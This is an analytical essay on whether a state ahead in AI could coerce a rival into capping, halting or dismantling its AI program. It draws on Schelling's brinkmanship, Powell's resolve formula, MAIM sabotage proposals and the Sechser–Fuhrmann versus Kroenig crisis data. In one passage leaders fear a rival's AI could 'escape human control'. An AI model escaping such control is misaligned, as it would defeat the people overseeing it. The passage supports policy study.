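# Resolve and capability in coercing a rival over its AI program

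## What does it mean to compel a rival, and what would be demanded over AI?

In international relations, coercion means using threats or limited force to change what another government does. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists asked what a government could get from an enemy it could hurt terribly but not conquer. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the theory to ask whether a state that moved well ahead in AI could make a rival stop or limit its own AI program, and by what means.

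The rivals in this debate are usually the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call both countries essential to any deal because most frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, happens there. They make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

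The idea of turning an American lead in AI into a settlement with China has at least two prominent versions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that Washington should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the milder claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give Washington leverage to draw cooperation from Beijing on AI governance, trade and other matters. Neither work covers in much detail what Washington should do if Beijing refuses, which is the case that coercion theory is mostly about.

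### Threats, force and offers

Suppose a rival government plans an unusually large training run, the months of computation that produce a new model, at a data center whose location everyone knows. The leading state's government wants to prevent the run.

The leading state could try *deterrence*, which uses a threat to keep another state from acting. It announces that it will disable the rival's data center with a cyberattack if the training run begins. If the threat works, the rival doesn't start the run and the leading state doesn't attack. *Compellence* uses threats or limited force to make another state do something, or undo something it has done. For example, if the run has already begun, the leading state demands that it end within two weeks, starts disrupting the center's power supply, and promises to stop the disruption once the run ends. *Brute force* takes or destroys the thing in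 dispute, so that the target's consent no longer matters, as when the leading state destroys the center with missiles. *Inducement* offers a benefit in exchange for compliance, such as advanced chips for a government that cancels its run.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separated brute force from coercion by asking whether the attacker needs anything from the victim. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," he wrote. A missile can flatten a data center, but it cannot make officials disclose their other data centers or keep engineers from starting again somewhere else. An attacker using force has to study the enemy's strength, while one making threats has to study what the enemy wants and fears. Force succeeds by being used, whereas a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

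The same strike can be brute force or coercion, depending on the attacker's aim. Schelling's example was the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. It was brute force if the aim was to remove French infantry as an obstacle, and coercion if the aim was to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable. Likewise, an attack on one data center is brute force if the attacker only wants that center gone, and compellence if the attacker wants the rival's government to fear for the next one and give in. Practitioners mix these up. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, cites a draft American doctrine publication that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

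The confusion could be harmful in the case of AI, because force alone may only delay a rival's program. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but that it is implausible they would halt AI progress permanently. It also raises the possibility that AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, leaving ballistic missiles as the only threat. A government that wants a lasting stop therefore needs the rival's cooperation, which it must get through compellence or inducement.

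### Why compelling is usually harder than deterring

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling began with who has to move first. A government that wants to deter makes its threat and waits for its opponent to move, while one that wants to compel has to act first and often has to keep up the punishment until the target complies. The compelling government must therefore choose a punishment that it can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work. Wildly disproportionate threats suit deterrence better, because a deterrent threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. A threat of nuclear war to end a training run that has already begun is hard to believe, and carrying it out would destroy what it was supposed to win.

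Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply but expire while compliance still matters. A three-month training run, for example, would be over well before a six-month ultimatum expired.

A demand to "go back" also raises the question of how far, which "stop where you are" does not. Schelling thought this problem was small for discrete, well-defined activities such as spy flights, where the answer is "none at all", and much worse for something like support to insurgents, which is complex and hard to observe. AI research looks more like support to insurgents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which is about how inspectors could police a research ban, deliberately leaves open which research the ban should cover.

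Finally, compliance visibly looks like submission. A government that yields to a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act anyway, but the Soviet government could not plausibly claim in 1962 that it had already been about to take its missiles out of Cuba. Schelling also recalled the view of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Chinese Nationalist troops, but that evacuating it under duress would be too damaging. Pressure can thus make a government more reluctant to grant the concession it is meant to extract. Schelling's partial remedy was to keep demands private or a little vague, so that the target could comply without embarrassment. This is poorly suited to AI, because a demand has to be exact for inspectors to check compliance, and a government would find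 it difficult to present foreign inspectors in its data centers as unrelated to the demand.

Compellence usually differs from deterrence, but the contrast shouldn't be pressed too far. President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba was meant to compel, yet it had some of the advantages of deterrence, because once the ships were in position the Soviet government had to decide whether to run into them. American export controls on AI chips are somewhat similar, in that they stay in place and their effect builds slowly. At present, though, they mostly deny China the chips, whatever Beijing decides. They would become a means of compellence if Washington offered to lift them in return for a halt to China's AI program.

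The best-known scheme for threats over AI is called deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which states preventively sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. In a companion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine China ahead and close to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), and the US threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the scheme as using the threat of sabotage to coerce rivals into limiting their AI development, and doubts that it would be stable.

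A demand that a rival shut down AI work in progress is compellence, even if the state making the demand calls it deterrence. Schelling observed that a threat meant to stop something an opponent is already doing has much of the character of compellence, because the opponent must change its behavior and the coercer may have to act first. The United States and China both have frontier programs running, but a threat against a step that neither has taken, such as a training run ten times larger than any so far, can still be deterrence.

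### Capability, stakes and resolve

*Capability* is a state's ability to destroy things, inflict pain and protect itself. In a contest over AI, the relevant measure is the *AI margin*, which is how far one state's AI, and the power it gets from that AI, exceeds a rival's. *Stakes* are what a side gains by winning and loses by giving in. *Resolve* is the greatest risk of disaster a side will accept before it gives in, which theorists calculate from the stakes.

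Resolve and capability can favor different sides. In the 1960s, the United States was far stronger than North Vietnam and tried to coerce it. *Coercion Theory* recounts that North Vietnam ended up coercing the United States, by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lays out the argument behind MAIM, which shows how resolve can differ from capability in a contest over AI. In this argument, China's government expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it turns to sabotage, and the American government backs down rather than risk a third world war. The United States has the better AI but still yields because it will not accept as much risk as China. Each step is open to dispute, but a larger American lead in AI would not by itself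 prevent this outcome, and might make it more likely if it made China's leaders more afraid of what losing would mean.

### Four demands

A demand that a rival "stop" its AI program could mean several things, some of which would require much larger concessions than others. The most detailed accounts of compliance come from proposals for voluntary agreements in which both sides accept the same limits. A coerced agreement might bind only the weaker side, which would make each demand more burdensome than it appears in those proposals.

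The mildest demand is that the rival *accept inspection*. More severe demands would also depend on inspection, because governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government would declare its AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

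Admitting inspectors is in one sense the easiest concession to reverse, since a government can expel them in a day, but it cannot take back what they have learned. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the costs of their plan, and a foreign power that knows the location of every large cluster can use that knowledge to choose bombing targets. For a government that already fears attack, letting inspectors in may be a bigger concession than it seems to the side asking for it.

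The next demand is a *cap on the largest training runs*. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so China would be giving up a scale of training that its companies have already reached. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would still improve models below the limit.

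A cap is also quick to undo, because the hardware stays where it is. Treaties commonly let a party withdraw after a notice period, and Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement. He bases this on how quickly a latecomer that already had the chips could build a data center to run them. The fastest frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take twelve. A government that had kept both its chips and its buildings could break the cap sooner, as soon as its engineers could prepare a run.

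To *stop frontier development* is a larger demand, since it covers research as well as computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a halt in which companies would have to end research on frontier capabilities but could, for instance, go on serving existing models to customers, so ordinary users might notice little. The evidence of compliance would be closed projects and reassigned staff, which inspectors cannot count the way they count chips, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The rival could resume fairly easily, because its researchers, chips and models would all still be in the country, but it would find it hard to make up the lost time if the leading state had carried on in the meantime. That would probably be the rival's main worry in a coerced halt, though a mutual halt would mostly remove the problem.

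The harshest demand is to *dismantle the program*. The drafts described above do not go that far; Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications. Dismantling would presumably mean closing the data centers, surrendering or destroying the chips, deleting the trained models and breaking up the research teams. Finke's four to twelve months is a rough guide to how long it would take to replace the buildings. Replacing the chips could take China much longer, because its laboratories, according to Anthropic, depend heavily on smuggled American chips and on data centers abroad. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it campaigns for tighter export controls, but a state that cannot make or buy enough advanced chips would clearly have trouble replacing the ones it lost.

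Dismantling a rival's AI program would not remove the know-how behind it. Situational Awareness claims that someone could convey the key algorithmic recipes in an hour-long call, and a trained model is a file that an official could copy and hide before inspectors arrived. The rival could therefore rebuild the program if it had chips, and the leading state would have to guard against that for years. Schelling pointed out that when compliance means not resuming something, the coercer needs a guarantee, a hostage, or a threat it can repeat.

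## Why might resolve matter more than superior strength?

A government that wants a rival to cap its training runs or give up its AI program has to make refusal look worse than compliance. A stronger government should find this easier if it can protect itself, because it can do more harm and suffer less in return. Its advantage is much less clear when both sides have a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States and Russia have had one for decades, and China probably has one too. Schelling and later theorists argued that between such states the advantage goes to whichever side is willing to run the greater risk of disaster, even if it is weaker.

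### Why a threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe

If Washington threatened nuclear war over a training run, Chinese leaders would expect it to back off rather than invite retaliation on American cities, unless they believed Washington considered the resulting AI as catastrophic as that retaliation. A Chinese threat to answer American pressure with nuclear war would be hard to believe for the same reason.

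Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who built a mathematical model of the Cuban missile crisis, describe a threat as a rule for responding to the other side with an action that would hurt both. A careful strategist threatens no more than necessary, because the threat may fail or the threatened action may happen by accident. If a threat were sure to work, it could be as large as the strategist liked.

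Robert Powell, a political scientist who turned much of Schelling's reasoning into formal models, asks in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) why the two sides' capabilities don't cancel out, leaving neither able to coerce the other. Each side can inflict harm that outweighs anything the other might gain from a conflict. Having more warheads doesn't obviously help, as Robert Jervis, another leading theorist of nuclear weapons, argued in his 1979 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*. If each side can destroy the other whatever happens, the side with the larger arsenal still loses its cities.

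### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would never choose nuclear war may still enter a confrontation it cannot fully control. American leaders who would not accept certain destruction to stop a training run might accept a 2 percent chance of it, and Chinese leaders could believe that they would.

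In a crisis over AI, the leading state might disrupt the power supply to a rival's data center and demand that the rival end its training run. The rival might refuse and put its missile forces on alert. If the leading state then sends bombers and submarines closer, the rival might move its mobile launchers out of their bases. Each step makes nuclear war more likely, even though neither government has decided to start one. In this kind of contest, called *brinkmanship*, either government can end the danger at any time by giving in, and each hopes the other will do so first.

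The theory depends on war being able to start without anyone deciding to start it, and *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. An early-warning system can produce a false signal, which officers are more likely to take for a real attack if their country is already fighting. Troops can misread a map or do more than their government wanted. Strikes on communications can also damage an enemy's ability to retaliate, which might push its leaders to take drastic steps while they still can. A cyberattack on a data center could plausibly have the same effect if the center shared networks or power lines with the armed forces.

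Schelling compared contests in which both sides risk nuclear war to rocking a boat. If the boat tips over, everyone gets wet, including the strongest person in it. Strength may help someone rock the boat harder, but it doesn't make falling in any less unpleasant, and the person who minds getting wet least can hold out longest. Similarly, a state that can win every battle short of nuclear war may still give in first if it has less reason than its rival to accept the danger.

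Brinkmanship doesn't require recklessness, although critics have often assumed it does. Powell describes governments that repeatedly face terrible choices and are very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down. He thinks the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of the Cuban missile crisis fits this description, even though Trachtenberg took brinkmanship to mean an eagerness to run risks. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials believed war could come without a cold-blooded decision to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit Soviet options. Judging by the numbers from Dixit and colleagues' model, the crisis came very close to disaster.

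### Calculating resolve

Powell calculates a state's resolve from three payoffs: *w* if the state wins the dispute, *s* if it submits, and *d* if events end in disaster, which for Powell is a nuclear strike. The status quo counts as 0, so *s* and *d* are normally negative.

Suppose the state could be sure of winning by running a risk *r* of disaster. It would then get *w* with probability 1 − *r* and *d* with probability *r*, so its expected payoff would be

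(1 − *r*)*w* + *rd*.

Holding out is worthwhile as long as this is at least as good as submitting:

(1 − *r*)*w* + *rd* ≥ *s*.

Rearranging gives *r* ≤ (*w* − *s*)/(*w* − *d*). The largest risk that satisfies the condition is the state's resolve:

*R* = (*w* − *s*)/(*w* − *d*).

The top of the fraction measures the stakes, and the bottom is the difference between winning and disaster. A state's resolve therefore rises if it has more to gain from winning or more to lose from submitting, and falls if disaster would be worse. Powell's version is the same except that it has plus signs, because he writes the costs of submission and disaster as positive numbers.

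The payoffs in the table below are invented, and only show how the formula works.

| Case | *w* | *s* | *d* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 20 | −10 | −100 | 0.25 |
| Rival facing a minor demand | 10 | −10 | −100 | 0.18 |
| Rival facing a demand that threatens its survival | 10 | −80 | −100 | 0.82 |
| Leading state that would suffer half as much in a war | 20 | −10 | −50 | 0.43 |

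If the leading state makes a minor demand, such as a modest limit on the largest training runs, it would run a risk of up to 25 percent to get its way. The rival would run a risk of only 18 percent to resist, so it yields. (The rival's *w* is above zero because a government that faces down a demand might gain some prestige or discourage the next demand.) If the leading state instead insists that the rival dismantle its whole program, and the rival's leaders think this would put their survival at risk, their loss from submitting rises from 10 to 80 and their resolve rises to 82 percent. The leading state's resolve is still 25 percent, so it gives up long before the rival would. The outcome changes because the demand is different, even though each side has the same weapons and chips in both cases.

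With these numbers, the rival becomes the more resolute side well before its survival is at stake. This happens once it would lose more than 17.5 by submitting, which is less than twice its loss from meeting the minor demand. A leading state that won a small concession easily could therefore misjudge how the rival would respond to a somewhat larger demand. Offering the rival a benefit in return for compliance would weaken its resolve by reducing its loss from submitting.

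The formula also applies only when *R* is below 1, and this limit matters for AI. A government that thought submission at least as bad as disaster would have an *R* of 1 or more, and no risk of disaster would persuade it to give in. Powell's model doesn't cover such a government, because it assumes that both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in. That government's threat to fight would also be believable without any element of chance, since it would rather fight than submit.

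Multiplying all of one state's payoffs by ten, or adding the same amount to each, leaves its *R* unchanged. The −10 for the leading state and the −10 for the rival therefore need not represent the same amount of suffering, and applying the theory doesn't involve deciding which country a nuclear war would hurt more. Each state's *R* depends on how bad submission would be compared with its own idea of disaster. That is still hard to measure, and an outsider who assigned a government *s* = −80 instead of −30 would be making a judgment about its fears that no intelligence report could settle.

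### What superior strength could change

The example may be unfair to the leading state because it gives that state no benefit from its strength. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from brinkmanship theory and argues that nuclear superiority affects who wins by increasing a state's resolve. A state with the superior arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, because it can destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. Its *d* in the formula is therefore less terrible, so it can run more risk. On this view, superiority helps to produce resolve, so choosing between them to explain who wins a crisis is partly a false choice. Kroenig also reports supporting data from 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises.

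The last row of the table applies Kroenig's argument to the leading state. If that state could halve the harm it would suffer, its *d* would improve from −100 to −50 and its resolve would rise from 0.25 to 0.43. It would still have far less resolve than its rival, at 0.82, and would need a much greater reduction in harm to surpass it.

Superiority matters more for moderate demands. Suppose the rival would lose 30 by submitting, which gives it a resolve of 0.36. The leading state would fail with a resolve of 0.25 and succeed with 0.43. Kroenig's argument is therefore compatible with the view that stakes matter most when they are extreme. A leading state could reasonably hope that its strength would win it a cap on training runs, or perhaps inspections, but doubt that it would get a program dismantled.

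Powell studied a similar change when he asked how a national missile defense would affect the United States in a crisis with a small nuclear state. He found that, by reducing the expected harm from an attack, a defense would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make the other state more likely to back down, though the effect would be modest unless the defense was very good. He also found that a defense would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, unless it was extremely effective, because a better protected American government would press its interests harder. The government would choose to run more risk even if it correctly judged the quality of its defense. If superior AI gave the leading state better protection, the same could well happen in a dispute over AI.

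Strength could also matter in the fighting before a nuclear war. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, concedes that standard brinkmanship models give military power almost no role, largely by assumption. In some real crises, using more force seems to have improved leaders' chances in the dispute but also made nuclear escalation more likely. When Powell built this trade-off into the model, he found that a challenger uses less military power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. So a leading state might hold back much of its strength against a rival fighting for its survival.

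One way to ease the trade-off is to threaten a limited conventional success. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary with such a threat if it can achieve the success without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Disabling an isolated civilian data center might qualify, but destroying a program spread over many sites, some of them close to military bases, probably would not. The threat of a limited success would also put little pressure on a government that expected to lose everything by complying.

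Schram comes closest to reviving the ordinary intuition that the stronger side has the advantage. In his model, evenly matched forces fight for longer, and a longer conflict allows more time for an accident. A lopsided conflict ends quickly and is therefore less likely to turn nuclear. Let *p* be the probability that the defending side wins the conventional fight, *n* the rate at which nuclear accidents threaten to end the conflict, and *α* a number that sets how fast conventional fighting ends it. The chance of a nuclear exchange is then

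*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

In another invented case, where *n* and *α* are equal, an even fight has a 20 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. That risk falls to about 8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. Schram suggests that this logic may help explain why Soviet forces crushed the 1956 Hungarian uprising decisively rather than with restraint.

A much stronger state can win quickly, which leaves less time for accidents, but this advantage may not extend to the demands that a rival would resist most. Schram assumes that the prize is important but not a matter of survival to either side, so neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it. If the rival's leaders did think their survival was at stake, a swift defeat might itself lead them to use nuclear weapons on purpose. The stronger state would then gain little from shortening the time for accidents.

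### Uncertainty and bluffing

If each government knew the other's resolve, as in the worked example, there would be no crisis. The less resolute side would see that it was going to lose and would give in, or refrain from making its demand, before running any risk. Powell points out that neither side needs exact figures, as long as both know who is more resolute. Brinkmanship crises therefore happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks it has a fair chance of outlasting the other.

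Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which governments bid with risk instead of money. The side willing to run more risk wins, but both sides bear the risk reached when the first of them quits. A government that expects to be outbid should not bid. One that is unsure has to weigh the chance that its opponent is about to quit against the growing danger of disaster.

Because of this uncertainty, governments generally stop well short of their full resolve. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Its resolve is the most it would risk if winning were guaranteed, but in a real crisis a little more risk only somewhat improves its chance of winning. The leading state would quit long before a rival with a resolve of 0.82 faced an 82 percent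 chance of nuclear war over its AI program.

Powell finds that danger is low when one side is clearly more resolute, and highest when it is hard to tell which side is. In a dispute over AI, the leading state might come to think that its own survival was at stake too, if its leaders feared that the rival's AI would escape human control or be used to dominate them. Changing the leading state's *s* in the example from −10 to −80 raises its resolve to 0.83, almost level with the rival's 0.82. Neither government could measure the other's resolve nearly that precisely, so both might press on, believing the other would yield. Two governments that each see the contest as existential are probably in more danger than a strong government facing a desperate weak one.

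Uncertainty also makes bluffing worthwhile. In Powell's model, a state does better the more resolute its opponent believes it to be, because the opponent quits sooner. Beijing would therefore have an incentive to call its AI program vital to national survival, and Washington to say that it could never tolerate the program, whether or not either government believed its own claim. Such statements alone carry little information. Each government learns more from seeing the other stay in the crisis as the danger grows, but it can learn this way only by staying in and facing the same danger.

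Powell makes two simplifications that fit AI poorly. He keeps the payoffs fixed throughout the crisis, and he lets each government choose only when to quit. If a disputed training run continued during the crisis, the rival would get closer to a finished model every day, and both sides' stakes might change. The governments could also slow or speed up the growth of risk. Powell suspects that a state that expected to win at a given level of fighting would try to make escalation less likely, and that this might give some support to the old idea of "escalation dominance", that superiority at each level of violence is an advantage even between nuclear powers.

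### A state is not one person

The formula assigns each state one set of payoffs, as if it were a single person. A president who would lose office by submitting may find submission much worse than the rest of the country does, and a general or the head of an AI company may see the dispute differently from both. Brinkmanship also works only because governments do not fully control their forces, yet in the model a government that decides to quit can do so in time. A leader might give in when the risk reaches 20 percent and then find that a submarine commander had not received the order.

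Emotions are a further difficulty. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that they can bring chance into bargaining in ways the rational model doesn't account for. An angry or humiliated leader could hold out beyond the point where the stakes justified it, and a frightened one could give in well before. This weakens predictions about particular crises more than it weakens the general claim that higher stakes make governments more stubborn.

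A more basic doubt is whether wars begin by accident. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, an exchange among scholars, says Schelling's threat rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility, and recalls Trachtenberg's warning against strategists dealing in lofty abstractions. If leaders keep firm control of events, a crisis contains little risk for either side to exploit, and the side that is stronger in conventional or cyber operations has a freer hand. But coercion works through what leaders believe, and Trachtenberg himself concludes that senior officials in the Cuban crisis thought war could come without anyone choosing it.

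## What does the record of threats and nuclear crises show?

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seem to contradict each other. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied demands backed by military threats and concluded that nuclear weapons don't help a state get what it demands. Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers and concluded that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win. Both results matter for a state that hopes to turn a lead in AI into leverage. Neither study measured very well how much worse giving in would be for one side than for the other, which brinkmanship theory treats as decisive.

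### Demands backed by military threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) analyzes 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, from a list compiled by Sechser. In each case, a government demanded a change in the status quo and threatened military force if it didn't get one. About 30 percent of the threats succeeded. In a later summary, Sechser and Fuhrmann put the success rate at 20 percent for governments with nuclear weapons and more than 30 percent for governments without them. After controlling for other differences, they found that governments with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than those without them.

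Most of the ten-point gap comes from the years before anyone had nuclear weapons, so it shouldn't be taken to mean that they make threats less effective. Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger counted the same data again in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They found that since 1945, nuclear challengers had succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (20 percent) and non-nuclear challengers in 16 of 69 (23 percent), which is no real difference.

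Superior conventional forces had no significant effect either. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) wrote in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that this was unsurprising because scholars had known for decades that powerful states are not especially good at coercion. Leaders of weak states can gain a reputation for toughness and support at home by standing up to a powerful state.

The challenger's behavior during the crisis did matter. Challengers that mobilized troops or demonstrated force were nearly five times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. This fits brinkmanship theory fairly well, because moving troops is expensive and makes war more likely, so it is better evidence of resolve than a speech. But governments probably mobilize more readily when they care a lot about the dispute or expect to win it. If so, some of the challengers that mobilized would have succeeded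 anyway, and a leading state couldn't expect to multiply its chances by five just by moving bombers.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain their results by arguing that a compellent threat is more likely to work when the challenger could seize the disputed item itself and when carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. In their example, Pakistan could hardly take Kashmir by a nuclear attack on the Indian forces there, because it would kill people of Pakistan's own ethnicity and religion and might leave some of the land uninhabitable. Pakistan could threaten to destroy New Delhi instead, but carrying that out could bring sanctions, diplomatic isolation and even military intervention, as well as Indian retaliation. Pakistan has also lived without Kashmir for decades, so Indian leaders would doubt that it wanted the territory badly enough to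 accept those consequences.

The two conditions may be more useful for thinking about AI than the result on nuclear weapons, because superior AI could help a state meet them in ways that a nuclear arsenal can't. If the leading state could disable all of its rival's large data centers by cyberattack, it could take much of what it was demanding without the rival's consent, and the rival would gain less by refusing. It's less clear that the leading state could attack without serious consequences for itself, because a rival with a second-strike capability could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the cyberattack killed no one.

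The argument that nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the challenger too much also assumes that the challenger's survival is not at stake. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, says it rarely is. In a review of the book in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Dan Reiter thought that the conditions for successful nuclear coercion were somewhat more common than they claimed, and that a government with enough at stake might not care much about an international backlash. A leading state might be in that position if it believed its rival's AI could destroy it. Its threats would then be easier to believe than most of those on Sechser's list, although the rival might be equally convinced that its own survival was at stake.

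### Crises between nuclear powers

Kroenig tested his theory that a superior arsenal strengthens a state's resolve on 20 crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides. He took them from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a long-established catalog of crises. He divided the crises into pairs of opposing states and entered each pair twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 entries (called "directed dyads" in political science). States with the larger arsenal won in 54 percent of their entries, and states with the smaller one won in 15 percent. When he used a statistical model to hold other factors constant, the figures were 64 percent and 6 percent.

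| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, entered as 52 directed dyads |
| Success | The threat won at least some compliance | The state achieved its basic goals |
| Deterrence | Excluded | Included |
| Effect of nuclear weapons | None for having them | Large for having more of them |
| Effect of conventional superiority | Not significant | Not significant between nuclear-armed states |

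The two studies could both be right, since having nuclear weapons is different from having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent. But the three scholars didn't see it that way and argued about it at length on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2013.

Kroenig (2013) criticized the list of threats because almost nothing in the published results predicted success, and in some of the additional tests weaker states seemed to be better at coercion than stronger ones. He took this as a sign that the data were flawed. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that researchers should judge a dataset by how it was gathered and shouldn't reject it because the findings are unwelcome. They are right as a rule, but a list on which strength makes no difference still needs an explanation. Selection effects, raised later in the debate, are the most convincing one.

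Sechser and Fuhrmann began their criticism of Kroenig with a weak point, that the superior side had won only 10 of his 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. In their own table, eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The inferior side alone won only two, the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola in 1975, so the superior side won five times as often. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, made essentially this point. By his count, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 percent.

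Their objection to the choice of cases is much stronger. In 1964, the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. Moscow denounced the operation, and Kroenig counted this as an American victory, although Washington had neither demanded nor won any concession from Moscow. He also counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory over China. If American nuclear weapons had any effect there, they deterred an attack on Taiwan, which tells us little about whether Washington could make Beijing give up something it already has.

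Kroenig answered that the line between deterrence and compellence is often blurry. The Cuban missile crisis could be either, depending on whether the status quo was the situation just before the Soviet missiles arrived or just after. This is a reasonable defense of including Cuba, but it doesn't justify including the Congo.

### How much depends on the coding

With only 20 crises, a few decisions about how to classify them, such as how to count allies' weapons, can change the result. Kroenig compared arsenals one pair of countries at a time, so his data give the Soviet Union nuclear superiority over Britain and France in the Berlin Wall crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Britain and France were also relying on the American arsenal. They counted the crisis as a defeat for the superior side, whereas Kroenig's method had turned it into four entries supporting his theory. When they added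 allies' weapons together, the effect of superiority disappeared.

Kroenig replied with the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt while Moscow was threatening them. Counting American warheads on the British side would make no sense there. Both examples are good, which suggests that no single rule for allies will work and that analysts have to judge each crisis separately.

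Scholars don't always agree on who won a crisis. The ICB project recorded the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 as a stalemate, and Kroenig changed this to a Soviet victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected to the change, though in their 2017 book they accepted that Soviet nuclear threats had worked and called the victory "feeble".

*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013), a draft paper from Harvard, reran Kroenig's analysis. It first addressed a statistical problem. Kroenig's data enter each pair of countries twice, so a US victory over the Soviet Union in a crisis also appears as a Soviet defeat, which is not separate evidence. The usual remedy is to group the linked entries when calculating the result's uncertainty. Kroenig had done this, but a coding error made his software find 17 groups instead of 26.

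The standard test estimates how often a relationship at least this strong would turn up by chance if superiority made no difference. The published figures implied about 0.3 percent. Before changing any judgments about the crises themselves, Higgins and colleagues corrected the groups, which raised the figure to 3.9 percent. They then corrected for the small number of groups, which raised it to 7.2 percent, just above the conventional cutoff of 5 percent.

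They then questioned several of those judgments. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and Israel probably had none during the Six-Day War of 1967. It was also unclear whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal around 2000, since estimates ran from practically zero to 90 warheads for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. Two of the ten wins for the superior side in Sechser and Fuhrmann's table are Indian victories over Pakistan from those years. Even with the milder of the two statistical corrections, dropping a single crisis, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, made the result insignificant, as did dropping Britain and France. Kroenig had reported that his finding held when he removed states with a nuclear-armed protector, but evidently it didn't hold when the statistics were corrected as well.

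Superiority may still help. A relationship that would arise by chance 7 percent of the time may well be real, and ten wins against two is suggestive even without the Congo and the two Indian victories. But the 64 and 6 percent figures don't deserve much weight.

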